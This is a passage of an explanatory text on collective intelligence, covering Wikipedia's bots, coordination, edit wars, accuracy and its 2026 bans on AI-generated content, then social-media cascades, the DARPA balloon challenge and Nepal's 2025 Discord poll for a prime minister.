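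Some programs, called bots, act without waiting for a person. The best known, ClueBot NG, reverts vandalism, meaning it restores the version of the page before the edit. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot learned from a large set of edits that people had already sorted into vandalism and constructive work, not from handwritten rules. Its accuracy depends heavily on the size and quality of that set. When the bot deletes an obscenity from the purring article, it applies the past judgments of many human patrollers, much as Google's models apply the judgments of its raters.

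Wikipedia corrected most vandalism quickly even when people did much of the work. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, described a study in which the median time to correction was four minutes. Patrollers caught most blatant vandalism within seconds. The rest lasted until an ordinary reader or editor happened to find it, and those waiting times followed a power function, in which most waits are short and a few are very long. Some vandalism could therefore last for months despite the four-minute median.

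In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) measured ClueBot NG's contribution by studying four periods in the first half of 2011 when the bot stopped working for days or weeks. The vast majority of the bot's reverts came within a minute of the edit, and no other tool acted so soon, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013). During the outages, the median time to revert a damaging edit nearly doubled. People reverted a smaller share of these edits at first, but the share eventually reached its usual level.

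The bot therefore removed vandalism faster, but not more thoroughly. Speed matters a good deal on a site with so many readers, because more of them see the damage with each extra minute. But the experiment could count only damage that somebody eventually noticed, so it couldn't measure how many plausible errors both the bot and the people missed.

Bots also revert each other, but these reverts are not necessarily conflicts. A revert means only that an earlier version replaced a later one, and one bot may remove another's work simply because the site no longer needs it. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) begin a later paper with a bot that took 20 days to remove work that dozens of other bots had maintained for years, and they use the example to question the conclusion that Wikipedia has lost control of its bots.

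This works because reverting a bad edit takes less effort than making it, so a modest number of patrollers can keep up with a larger number of vandals. If nobody reverts the sentence about cheetahs, it stays, and its survival is some evidence that it is true. That evidence is stronger on a busy page than on an obscure one, because knowledgeable people are more likely to have read the sentence and agreed with it.

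### How much editors do without talking

Removing an obscenity is stigmergy in its simplest form, because the damaged page itself prompts the repair. Rezgui and Crowston examined whether editors also write substantial material this way. They studied two articles, "Abraham Lincoln", which Wikipedians had rated as good, and "Business", which still lacked important content. For each edit to a line (roughly a paragraph), they identified the line's previous editor and checked whether the new editor had ever replied to the previous one on the article's talk page, where editors discuss the article.

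For "Abraham Lincoln", 82 percent of 19,534 such edits involved no reply between the two editors. For "Business" the figure was 99 percent of 5,248. Rezgui and Crowston left out bots and sorted the edits by what the later editor had done:

| What the later editor did | Lincoln, undiscussed | Lincoln, discussed | Business, undiscussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged the paragraph | 20% | 1% | 40% |
| Repaired damage | 15% | 0% | 28% |
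| Made a minor fix | 23% | 28% | 13% |
| Made a larger change after a minor edit | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| Made a larger change after a larger change | 29% | 60% | 13% |

About two thirds of the undiscussed work on "Business" was damage and its repair, which needs little discussion. The last row covers cases where both editors made substantial changes to the same paragraph. On "Abraham Lincoln" this happened thousands of times without a reply, but it made up a much larger share of the discussed edits than of the undiscussed ones.

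These percentages are an uncertain measure of stigmergy. Rezgui and Crowston think they may be too low, because once an editor had replied to another even once, all of that editor's later changes to the other's work counted as discussed. They may also be too high, because an editor could have read the talk page without writing on it or discussed the paragraph with somebody else, and because the count includes people who revised their own paragraphs. Two editors may also make compatible changes because they share an idea of what a biography should contain, rather than in response to each other's text.

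In *Effects of stigmergic and explicit coordination on Wikipedia article quality* (2020), Crowston and Rezgui studied whether undiscussed edits improve an article. They followed 23 articles through 2015, which gave them 296 yearly observations. ORES scored each article's quality on a five-point scale at the start of each year, and Crowston and Rezgui tested how well the previous year's edits predicted that score. They counted an edit as discussed if the editor also wrote on the talk page during the same work session.

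Doubling an article's undiscussed minor edits predicted a quality gain of about a quarter of a point, compared with about an eighth for undiscussed major edits and about a tenth for discussed major edits. Discussion by people who did not edit the article in the same session had no detectable effect. Crowston and Rezgui conclude that stigmergic (undiscussed) edits seem to have the biggest effect on quality.

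For major edits, that conclusion depends on comparing the improvement predicted by doubling each kind of edit, discussed and undiscussed. The average article received 146 undiscussed major edits a year but only 39 discussed ones, so doubling the undiscussed ones takes far more edits. At those averages, one additional discussed major edit predicts roughly twice as much improvement as one additional undiscussed one. Discussion seems worthwhile for large changes, even though editors usually make them without it. Neither comparison is very secure, because both use only 23 articles.

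### What happens when editors disagree

Another editor might delete the cheetah sentence because it has no source, and the first editor might put it back. Editing alone can't settle the dispute, since each version prompts one of them to change it again. They need to talk, and to have a standard they both accept.

Wikipedia's written policies supply much of that standard. One requires a neutral point of view and another forbids original research, so an editor who has heard a cheetah purr still needs a published source to say that cheetahs purr. Editors cite these rules constantly, often by their initials. According to The Signpost, *The role of conflict in determining consensus on quality in Wikipedia articles* examined 147 conversations about the quality of the article on Australia and concluded that conflict had been productive because references to policy regulated it. The Signpost's reviewer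 doubted that evidence from one article could support a conclusion about some 29 million articles.

If the two editors still can't agree, they can ask uninvolved editors for opinions. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can lock a page or block an editor. On the English Wikipedia, an elected arbitration committee handles the worst disputes about people's behaviour. At these later stages, Wikipedia relies on rules and authority much as other organisations do.

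Who sets a wiki's rules affects its content. Han-Teng Liao compared the Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors set their own rules, with Baidu Baike, a rival user-written encyclopedia whose basic rules are set by employees of the internet company Baidu. According to The Signpost, Liao found that Baidu Baike gave more prominence to censoring politically sensitive material and was overrun with spam links, while Wikipedia's editors controlled outside links more strictly. Both sites have crowds of contributors, so crowd size can't explain the difference.

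### Political opponents as co-authors

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) found in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* that political opponents write good articles together. They used the complete edit history of the English Wikipedia up to December 2016 and focused on about 21,000 articles on American politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science.

The researchers inferred each editor's politics from the share of text the editor had contributed to articles on American conservatism rather than American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). People who had written little on either subject scored near zero. The researchers measured an article's polarization as the variance of its editors' scores. An algorithm trained on human ratings placed each article in one of six quality classes, from "stub" to "featured article". It matches the human rating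 exactly 63 percent of the time and comes within one class 91 percent of the time.

Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science were rated higher when the groups editing them were more polarized, after adjusting for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality class by almost 19 for political articles and roughly doubled them for articles on social issues and science.

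The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase, which is the difference between a group whose members all have the same score and a group divided evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size would raise the odds of a higher class by about 12 percent for political articles and by 2 or 3 percent for the others, so the effect is modest over the range in which most articles differ.

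Talk pages suggest how polarization might improve articles. The most polarized third of groups covered a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarized third but used a 23 percent more varied vocabulary, as though they were describing a few contested points in several ways. They also argued at greater length and cited policies more often, and abuse-detection software found less abuse in their discussions. One editor whom Shi and colleagues surveyed recalled an intense conflict on a page related to homosexuality but admitted that it had improved the article. Conflicts were nastier, and more often ended in bans, when a lone editor confronted a like-minded group.

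Editors chose where to work, so the study can't establish that mixing people's politics causes better articles. Perhaps people willing to edit alongside opponents are unusually patient. Shi and colleagues reply that Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so anyone who wants to influence what it says about climate change has to deal with others who want to do the same. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an exhausted editor can still leave. The study's measure of politics is also rough. It correlated at 0.35 with stated party identification, among only 28 American respondents.

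They also report that the average political score of an article's editors gets closer to zero as the number of editors grows, and they liken this to the programmers' saying that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow. That comparison goes too far, because a larger sample from a pool whose average is near zero will usually average near zero too, even if nobody corrects anybody else.

Still, disagreement plausibly helps, because opponents look for errors that allies overlook. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political differences among the Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength. In a like-minded community, one faction can gain control of the rules as well as the text, and the usual ways of correcting an article then no longer work against that faction.

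### Edit wars

Sometimes editors keep overriding each other, which Wikipedians call an edit war. In *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), Iñiguez, Török and colleagues built a mathematical model of how edit wars begin and end. In the model, each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, where the two ends are opposite views, such as supporting South Korea's or Japan's claim to a group of disputed islets. The article has a position A on the same scale.

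Editors affect each other through the talk page. If two editors' opinions differ by less than a certain tolerance, they move towards each other, and otherwise they ignore each other. Editors and the article also affect each other. If an editor's opinion is further from the article than a second tolerance, ε, the editor changes the article:

A → A + μ(x − A)

If the article is already within ε of the editor's opinion, the editor leaves it alone and moves towards it instead:

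x → x + μ(A − x)

The constant μ sets how far each edit moves the article toward the editor's opinion. With μ at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, an editor at 0.9 who finds the article at 0.5 moves it to 0.7. An editor at 0.2 then moves it to 0.45, which the first editor finds unacceptable.

If the same editors stay, the edit war always ends, because there is always some chance that a dissatisfied editor will make enough changes in a row to bring the article close enough to their own view to tolerate. The editor then starts to adopt the article's view. Groups whose opinions are too far apart never agree through talk alone, but editing a shared article eventually brings them together. This supports the idea that people who won't listen to each other can still coordinate through a common piece of work.

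Agreement can take an astronomically long time, though. When each edit makes only a small change, the article stays near the middle while extremists contest it almost indefinitely. With medium-sized changes, the article swings back and forth and then settles quickly, but close to one of the extremes. With large changes, the extremists quickly join the mainstream, while the article changes erratically. The model doesn't represent evidence, so the editors are no more likely to agree on a true position than on a false one.

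In practice, editors leave and newcomers replace them. When Iñiguez and colleagues added this to the model, the article could alternate between peace and war for as long as new people kept arriving, a pattern that qualitatively resembles the history of real disputes. A settled paragraph on a contested subject can therefore always be reopened, which is frustrating for the people who settled it but means that a wrong consensus can change.

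### How accurate the articles are

Edits and quality classes are indirect evidence of an article's accuracy. Algorithms rate articles by features of the text, and a long, tidy article with many references can still be wrong. Someone who knows the subject has to read the article to check whether it is right.

In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica for errors. It sent out 50 pairs of articles on the same subjects, without revealing which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found eight serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 lesser errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article.

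Giles reported in *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in the accuracy of its science entries. Encyclopaedia Britannica published a long rebuttal, complaining that within hours news organisations around the world had declared Wikipedia almost as accurate as Britannica. It also criticised the method, objecting among other things that reviewers had judged some Britannica entries from extracts. *Nature* replied and stood by its comparison.

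Britannica had a point about the headlines, since Wikipedia had about a third more lesser errors. The tie in serious errors is weak evidence of equal accuracy because there were only eight in total. Even if Wikipedia made serious errors twice as often as Britannica, eight errors would split evenly about one time in six. Still, it was remarkable in 2005 that experts found, on average, only one more error per article in the science articles of an encyclopedia anyone could edit than in Britannica's.

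The comparison covered well-established science when Wikipedia was less than five years old. It doesn't show how accurate Wikipedia is now, or how accurate it is on small companies, living people or wars. It also counted errors without weighting them by the article's length or number of readers.

Wikipedia's own test of accuracy is whether a statement has a reliable published source, and editors prefer secondary sources, which analyse the original evidence, to primary ones. *Getting to the Source*, a study summarised in The Signpost, classified 500 random citations from English articles as of May 2012. About 53 percent were to secondary sources, more than 30 percent to primary sources, and around 13 percent to tertiary sources such as other reference works. Editors evidently apply the preference loosely. Primary sources can be accurate, but they leave more of the interpretation to anonymous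 volunteers.

Reliance on published sources also limits how accurate Wikipedia can be. Editors can correct each other's errors, but not errors shared by all the literature they depend on. If every published account of purring repeats the same mistake, a conscientious editor will repeat it too, and will remove a correct but unpublished observation as original research.

### Who does the work, and what they leave out

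Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but most editors in Shi and colleagues' data had made only small contributions, such as fixing a typo, while a minority had written substantial amounts. The most active editor of Hillary Clinton's article estimated that protecting it from vandals took 15 hours a week.

This concentration may be one reason Wikipedia works. In 2008 Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut studied how editors coordinated and how the quality of articles changed over time. According to Crowston and Rezgui's summary of the results, coordination without discussion worked best when a small group made most of the contributions, because fewer people had to form a shared idea of the article. Discussion on talk pages was particularly useful early in an article's life.

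Shi and colleagues similarly found that, among articles of the same length and with the same number of edits, those with more editors had lower odds of a high rating. A new contributor helps by adding material or spotting errors, but also makes it more work to keep the article coherent. The averaging formula has no term for this work, because an extra guess about an ox doesn't interfere with the others.

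Volunteers also choose what to write about, and nobody can order them to finish articles on unpopular topics. The quality algorithm put 59 percent of the science articles in the two lowest classes and only 2 percent in the highest. The shortage of women among editors probably causes gaps too, since people tend to write about what they know and care about.

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007, fell for several years, and then levelled off. One explanation is that Wikipedia became less welcoming. Reverts rose to about 10 percent of all edits by 2010, and people tend to contribute less after others alter their work. A newcomer's first contact with the site is often through a bot or semi-automatic tool, so someone who made an honest mistake might receive a standard warning instead of help. Another explanation is that the easiest articles already existed, and the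 rest required more knowledge and more familiarity with the rules.

These causes are hard to separate because all of them grew with the encyclopedia. People who get reverted may also be less suited to the work and likely to leave anyway. But the first explanation describes a real drawback of the system that removes vandalism so quickly. Reverting a paragraph takes almost no effort, while the newcomer may have spent an evening writing it. If enough newcomers give up, Wikipedia eventually has fewer people to notice the errors that bots can't.

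### Rules on machine-written text

Wikipedia's patrols depend on bad edits taking less effort to undo than to make. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, threaten this advantage because anyone can use one to produce a well-formatted article in seconds. The article's false statements and invented references may look as credible as real ones, so a volunteer has to check each one. Bad edits are still easy to remove, but recognising them now takes longer than making them.

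The English Wikipedia first made it faster to remove AI-generated articles. Deleting an article normally involves a discussion, but administrators may immediately delete some kinds of plainly unsuitable page, a procedure known as speedy deletion. In 2025, editors extended this procedure to some AI-generated articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes. The new criterion, G15, requires solid evidence that a model wrote the text. More than 200 volunteers have also registered with AI Cleanup, a project that finds and removes such articles.

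Speedy deletion suits cases with obvious signs. By 2013, researchers had software that could identify articles that administrators would delete this way. Of the articles it flagged, 98 percent had been speedily deleted, and it found 97 percent of all speedily deleted articles. Fluent text from a language model has fewer obvious signs, and an editor who lightly revises it can remove most of them.

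Editors of the German Wikipedia went further in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that they banned text that people create or edit with language models, on discussion pages as well as in articles. Repeat offenders risk a permanent block. The ban also covers tools that make edits without a person reviewing each one, and editors may not cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated.

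Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, and to translate articles from other language editions if they check the whole translation for accuracy. They may also use it for research if they evaluate the results by hand. AI-generated images are acceptable only after discussion and in special cases, such as illustrating an article about image generators.

The proposed ban passed by 208 votes to 108. Several opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should need a two-thirds majority, or 211 of the 316 votes. Under that rule, the same opinions would have left the ban three votes short.

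The English Wikipedia followed on 20 March 2026 with a rule that, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with stated exceptions. An earlier guideline had forbidden only using them to create new articles from scratch. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. One exception lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own.

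AI agents, programs built on language models that can carry out tasks by themselves, were part of the reason. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause much more disruption than a human editor, even one using a language model.

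Wikipedia has relied on machine learning for years, so these rules don't reject all automation. ClueBot NG removes text but doesn't write any, and anyone can see its edits in the history and reverse them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, has an AI strategy for 2025–2028 that still treats AI as a tool for research, error detection and fighting vandalism. Editors object to software that writes the content, because it leaves people only the checking.

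The bans on AI-generated text are hard to enforce. German critics said that nobody has a reliable enough way to detect such text, and warned of endless arguments over suspected cases. Under the German policy, administrators should block people only on very clear evidence. This protects honest editors from false accusations, but it also means that careful users of language models will probably escape notice. The bans are likely to work best on obviously bad text and on editors who want to follow the rules.

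## How social media turn individual posts into coordinated action

A protest needs thousands of people in the same streets on the same day, whereas a Wikipedia article can go years before the right editor improves it. Social media help gather a crowd because a post about a protest also shows that its writer has joined, which may persuade readers to join. Researchers call this a cascade, meaning that behaviour spreads because each person who adopts it makes others more likely to do so. Cascades can gather people quickly, but they are much less useful for deciding what those people should do next.

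### Why similar crowds can behave differently

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how a cascade depends on the mix of people in a crowd. His main example, long before social media, was a riot. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if no one else does. Someone with a threshold of 80 waits until 80 others have joined, when rioting is fairly safe because the police are less likely to arrest any one member of a large crowd.

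Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

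The general rule is short. Let r be the share of the crowd that has joined so far, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. One step later, the share that has joined is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the cascade stops when F(r) = r, because nobody is left outside whose threshold is low enough. In the first crowd, the first rioter makes up 1 percent of the people, and 2 percent have thresholds of 1 percent or less, so the riot grows. In the second crowd only 1 percent do, so it stops.

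A more natural spread of thresholds can be just as sensitive as an evenly spaced one. Granovetter tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. When the standard deviation is slightly below 12.2, about six of the 100 people join, and when it is slightly above, nearly all of them do. The wider spread includes just enough people with low thresholds for the cascade to reach the large group near the average. Chance also matters. If thresholds are evenly spread across a whole city and each crowd of 100 is a random draw from it, about half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter, usually because they contain nobody with a threshold of 0.

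People pay more attention to friends than to strangers, which can change the result again. Somebody with a threshold of 50 percent holds back when 48 of 100 people have joined. But if 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and the person counts each friend twice, the count becomes 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Social media probably strengthen this effect, because people mostly see posts from accounts they follow or that the platform selects for them. Two people may therefore get opposite impressions of how many others have joined the same protest.

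Real crowds are probably less fragile than Granovetter's examples. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, objected that his people never make mistakes or act on a whim. They replaced the strict threshold T with a probability of taking part,

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where L is the percentage of the group already taking part and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds only about 3 percent of the time on average. But a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter now joins with a probability of about 45 percent, where Granovetter's version would never join. The missing person with threshold 1 no longer matters much, since someone else is likely to fill the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of individual randomness made the outcome for the group more predictable, especially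 in large groups.

Randomness can also start a cascade that would otherwise never begin. If all 100 people in a crowd have threshold 1, each will act only after someone else does, so in the strict model nobody acts, even though this crowd is far keener to act than the one with thresholds from 0 to 99. If people occasionally act before their threshold is met, the whole crowd may suddenly join in. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this might help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. They still agree with Granovetter that a cascade can stall even when most people want it to succeed, so a quiet social network is poor evidence that its members are content.

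### Recruits and spreaders in Spain

Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds, and it is hard to record who joined a riot and in what order. Twitter made this easier. In May 2011, tens of thousands of people marched in 59 Spanish cities to protest against the political response to the financial crisis and demand new forms of democratic representation. Hundreds then camped in city squares until the local elections a week later. Gonzalez-Bailon, Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, tracked 87,569 Twitter users from 25 April to 25 May. They used 70 hashtags to find 581,750 messages about the protests, by their estimate more than a third of the total, and recorded who followed whom.

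The researchers treated a user's first protest message as the moment of joining. They estimated each user's threshold as the share of followed accounts that had already joined. If a user followed 100 accounts and 50 had already posted about the protests, the estimate was 0.5. The estimates were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 1, with peaks at 0 and 0.5. Some people apparently needed no encouragement, and many joined when about half of the accounts they followed had.

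These numbers only approximate Granovetter's thresholds. A person who would have joined after seeing a tenth of their contacts join, but who checked Twitter only in the evening, might get an estimate of 0.5 because half had joined by then. People also tend to follow others like themselves, so two friends may join for the same reason without either persuading the other. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate social influence. They also couldn't measure what people saw on television or in newspapers, but the media hardly covered the movement before the first big march on 15 May, which allowed a partial check. If later recruits had mostly been responding to the news, more of them should have joined before any of their contacts did, and the researchers saw no significant shift of that kind.

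Timing mattered as well as numbers. Most users joined after a burst in which many of their contacts joined within a short period. The earliest participants were not sensitive to such bursts, but people with moderate thresholds were, and the researchers concluded that the late majority would not have joined without these moderate-threshold users. This roughly matches Granovetter's model, in which a cascade needs a continuous supply of people, each a little more cautious than the last.

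The people who joined first and the people who spread messages furthest held different positions in the network. The early participants were scattered all over it. To study how messages spread, the researchers linked two messages into a chain if a follower posted soon after the person they followed. Nearly all chains ended quickly, and the few that reached a large part of the network tended to start with users at its core. The researchers found this core by repeatedly removing the least connected users until only a densely linked group remained. Core users had many connections to people who were themselves well connected, so a user with a huge audience of otherwise isolated followers would not belong to the core.

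Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues think each process helped the other. Early participants were scattered, so some of the people they recruited were likely to be at the core, and messages from the core then reached new recruits everywhere. This would explain how a loose coalition of small groups could mobilise so many people without a central command. But the researchers had no data on reposts, so some of their chains may link people who posted about the same event independently. They also measured tweets, which take much less commitment than marching or camping out.

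### Paying people to recruit

The Spanish protesters had a cause, but in 2009 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether people would mobilise as quickly for a task that did not matter to them. On 5 December it put up ten red eight-foot weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. An intelligence analyst had said the problem was impossible to solve by conventional methods. A team from MIT that had learned of the contest only days earlier won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

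The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. Tang and colleagues (2011), in *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, illustrate the payments with a chain of four people. Alice invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, Carol invites Dave, and Dave finds a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. The last $250 goes to charity. However long the chain, the payments never use up the $4,000, because the finder takes half of it and each earlier person takes half of whatever remains. For a chain of r people the total is

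$4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r)

A simple reward of $4,000 to the finder would have discouraged people from telling others, since every new searcher would be a competitor. The MIT scheme still creates competitors, but it also pays people for the balloons their recruits find. Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, analysed the worst case, in which somebody already on the team is sure to find the balloon and new recruits only share out the chance of being the one. Suppose there are three searchers, each equally likely to find it, and two of them, Alice and Bob, know one more person they could invite. Alice can expect to earn:

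| | Bob invites nobody | Bob invites a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invites nobody | $667 | $500 |
| Alice invites a friend | $750 | $600 |

If only Alice invites a friend, there are four searchers. She has a one in four chance of $2,000 and a one in four chance of $1,000, for an expected $750. Alice does better by inviting her friend whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If both invite a friend, each expects $600, which is less than if neither had, but the team has more people looking. Pickard and colleagues showed that recruiting everyone remains in each person's interest in larger networks too, as long as no one person's recruits make up more than half of the total.

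The length of the payment chain also mattered. Pickard explained in MIT News' *A social network that ballooned* that if only the last two people in a chain had been paid, recruiters would have wanted their recruits to keep quiet. The scheme even gave people abroad a reason to help, because they might know somebody who knew somebody near a balloon. About a third of the tweets that spread word of the team came from outside the United States.

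The team recruited thousands of people within a few days because its invitations spread from many starting points, partly thanks to posts on busy websites. Its records contain 845 separate trees of invitations, the largest with 602 people. Excluding those who joined alone, each member recruited 0.93 others on average, and a chain of invitations eventually dies out when that average is below 1. The payments may also have mattered less than people usually assume. A team from Georgia Tech that promised all the prize money to charity still recruited about 1,400 people and found nine of the ten balloons.

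Finding true reports among false ones took more work than recruiting people. The MIT team received more than 200 reported sightings. Tang and colleagues say only 30 to 40 were accurate, while Pickard estimated about half shortly after the contest. Some rival teams sent false reports on purpose. The MIT team had no time to build software to detect fakes, so its members checked the reports themselves. They rejected a sighting in Florida because it came from an internet address near Los Angeles. They also doubted photographs that lacked the DARPA banner and attendant, which the agency had not announced in advance.

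The best way to spot fake reports was to check how closely the reports agreed. People who had really seen a balloon gave slightly different positions for it, such as a crossroads or a nearby landmark. Fake reports often gave exactly the same coordinates, which suggested that they came from a single source. The correlation formula for averaging also implies that ten identical reports may be no more informative than one.

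Sabotage was a bigger problem in later contests. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2011 DARPA challenge to reassemble shredded documents. The top crowd-based team, led by a veteran of the balloon contest, failed to finish, partly because attackers repeatedly wrecked other people's work. Wikipedia has a revert button for undoing such damage, but a puzzle platform doesn't unless someone builds one.

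Political division can hinder recruitment too. Rutherford and colleagues simulated a campaign that started among Democrats in Massachusetts and spread through Facebook friendships between US counties. The less willing people were to recruit or join members of the other party, the less often the campaign reached every state. Wyoming was the hardest to reach. Political opponents meet on Wikipedia because they want to change the same page, but they may never meet through a chain of invitations.

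### Fast crowds and slow decisions

The balloon hunt suited a crowd unusually well because one correct report was enough to locate each balloon, and DARPA told teams which of their guesses were right. In April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers, a task with neither advantage. They compared photographs of the crowd and picked out people with suspicious bags or expressions. After the FBI published pictures of two suspects, users decided that one of them resembled a missing university student, and the claim spread widely on Twitter. The student had nothing to do with the attack. His family received many accusations, for which Reddit apologised, before he was found dead.

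Thousands of people took part, but they were looking at the same few pictures and reading each other's theories, so their agreement added little evidence. A false accusation also did harm before anyone could check it, while a false balloon sighting had only wasted a few minutes of the MIT team's time.

A protest movement has to make decisions that nobody can easily check, such as whether to negotiate, what to demand and when to stop. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that social media allow movements to grow before they have learned how to make such decisions. Organising a large march once required months of meetings, fundraising and arguments, which were tedious but taught people to work together and settle disagreements. A movement that fills a square in a week skips this work. It may have no leaders whom its members trust to bargain for them, so when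 the government adapts, the protesters keep repeating the tactic that first succeeded, a problem Tufekci calls tactical freeze.

Threshold models suggest one reason she may be right. In Granovetter's model, people choose only whether to join, and each person who joins makes it easier for the next to do so. Once they are in the square, they have to choose among many plans, and they can't judge which is best from the number of people present. They need a different aggregation rule, such as a vote or a committee.

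### Choosing a prime minister on Discord

In September 2025, young protesters in Nepal tried to supply such a rule. The government had banned 26 social media platforms, and people already angry about corruption and unemployment organised demonstrations online. Security forces killed 22 young people near the parliament in Kathmandu on 8 September, according to *Nepal marks first anniversary of Gen Z movement* in The New Indian Express. The protests spread the next day, another 54 people died, and crowds burned the parliament, the Supreme Court and other government buildings. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, and the army imposed a curfew.

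With the government gone, the movement had not agreed on a candidate to replace it. Thousands of protesters met on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where the group Hami Nepal ran a server called Youth Against Corruption. Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’* describes a debate lasting hours, in which protest leaders faced difficult questions and participants tried to contact possible prime ministers. Organisers held several polls that week, and the favourite was Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice with a reputation for ruling against corruption.

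Estimates of how many people took part vary widely, partly because they count different things. The Discord server had more than 130,000 members at its peak, according to The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal’s new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement*. Al Jazeera reported that more than 10,000 people, including many Nepalis living abroad, joined the debate, and about 6,000 more watched on YouTube. One participant told the Indian news site BOOM that 30,000 to 35,000 were listening. Far fewer seem to have voted. The only exact count is 7,713 votes, in Ground News' *Nepal’s Gen Z Movement Crowns Former Chief Justice Sushila Karki*, but the figure is uncertain because Ground News compiles other outlets' reports. Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* gives Karki 50 percent of the vote. If both figures describe the same poll, fewer than 4,000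 people chose her.

Critics quoted by BOOM pointed out that several thousand anonymous users could not fairly represent Nepal's young people, who number at least 12.5 million. By Ground News's figure, there was less than one vote for every 1,500 young Nepalis. Older people and those without a good internet connection presumably had even less say. The polls also ran alongside the debate, and local media broadcast the open votes, so early support for Karki may have attracted more, as early rioters attract others. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the country wanted, though that doesn't make Karki a bad choice.

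The poll also probably did not decide the matter by itself. Kiran Garimella, who studies social media at Rutgers University, told BOOM that this account was a "dangerous oversimplification" and that a core group of organisers had more likely backed a candidate strategically. President Ram Chandra Paudel formally appointed Karki prime minister on 12 September, after consulting political leaders and representatives of civil society. BTI Project, a German research programme on democracy, attributes her appointment to a nonpartisan image that made her acceptable to both the political establishment and the protesters. Elcano gives the poll more weight, saying that the president and military leaders accepted its result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. The two accounts are compatible, because the Discord users proposed a candidate whom the institutions were willing to appoint.

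Nepal is therefore a partial exception to Tufekci's account. Within four days, the protesters moved from marching to debating to agreeing on a candidate, so their tactics did not freeze. But they had help that many movements lack. The government had already fallen, the army did not defend it, and the president needed a candidate quickly. The protesters were also more organised than the word "leaderless" implies, since Hami Nepal ran the server and protest leaders answered questions there. And it is much easier for a large group to choose between a few well-known people than to agree on the details of a law against corruption.

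The next stage depended on ordinary politics. Karki's interim government held an election on 5 March 2026, which the Rastriya Swatantra Party won. It was an existing party with candidates and a programme, and Balendra Shah, a former rapper, leads it in government. In April an official inquiry reported that 51 of the 76 people who died had been shot, many in the head or chest, and recommended further investigation of several officials, including Oli.

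At the first anniversary, former protesters disagreed about what they had achieved. One, Aastha Shrestha, said in The Straits Times' *Nepalis mark a year since deadly protests that toppled government* (2026) that the effect on politics had been worth it, despite the terrible loss of life. The activist Tanuja Paudel told followers on social media that the government had not fully met any of the movement's demands. The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026) reported that injured protesters and bereaved families complained of broken promises about medical care and jobs. The politicians who lost power emphasise the destruction of 9 September, while the new government emphasises the killings of 8 September. According to The Kathmandu Post, neither side has fully pursued accountability for both days.

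## How feeds and Community Notes combine people's reactions

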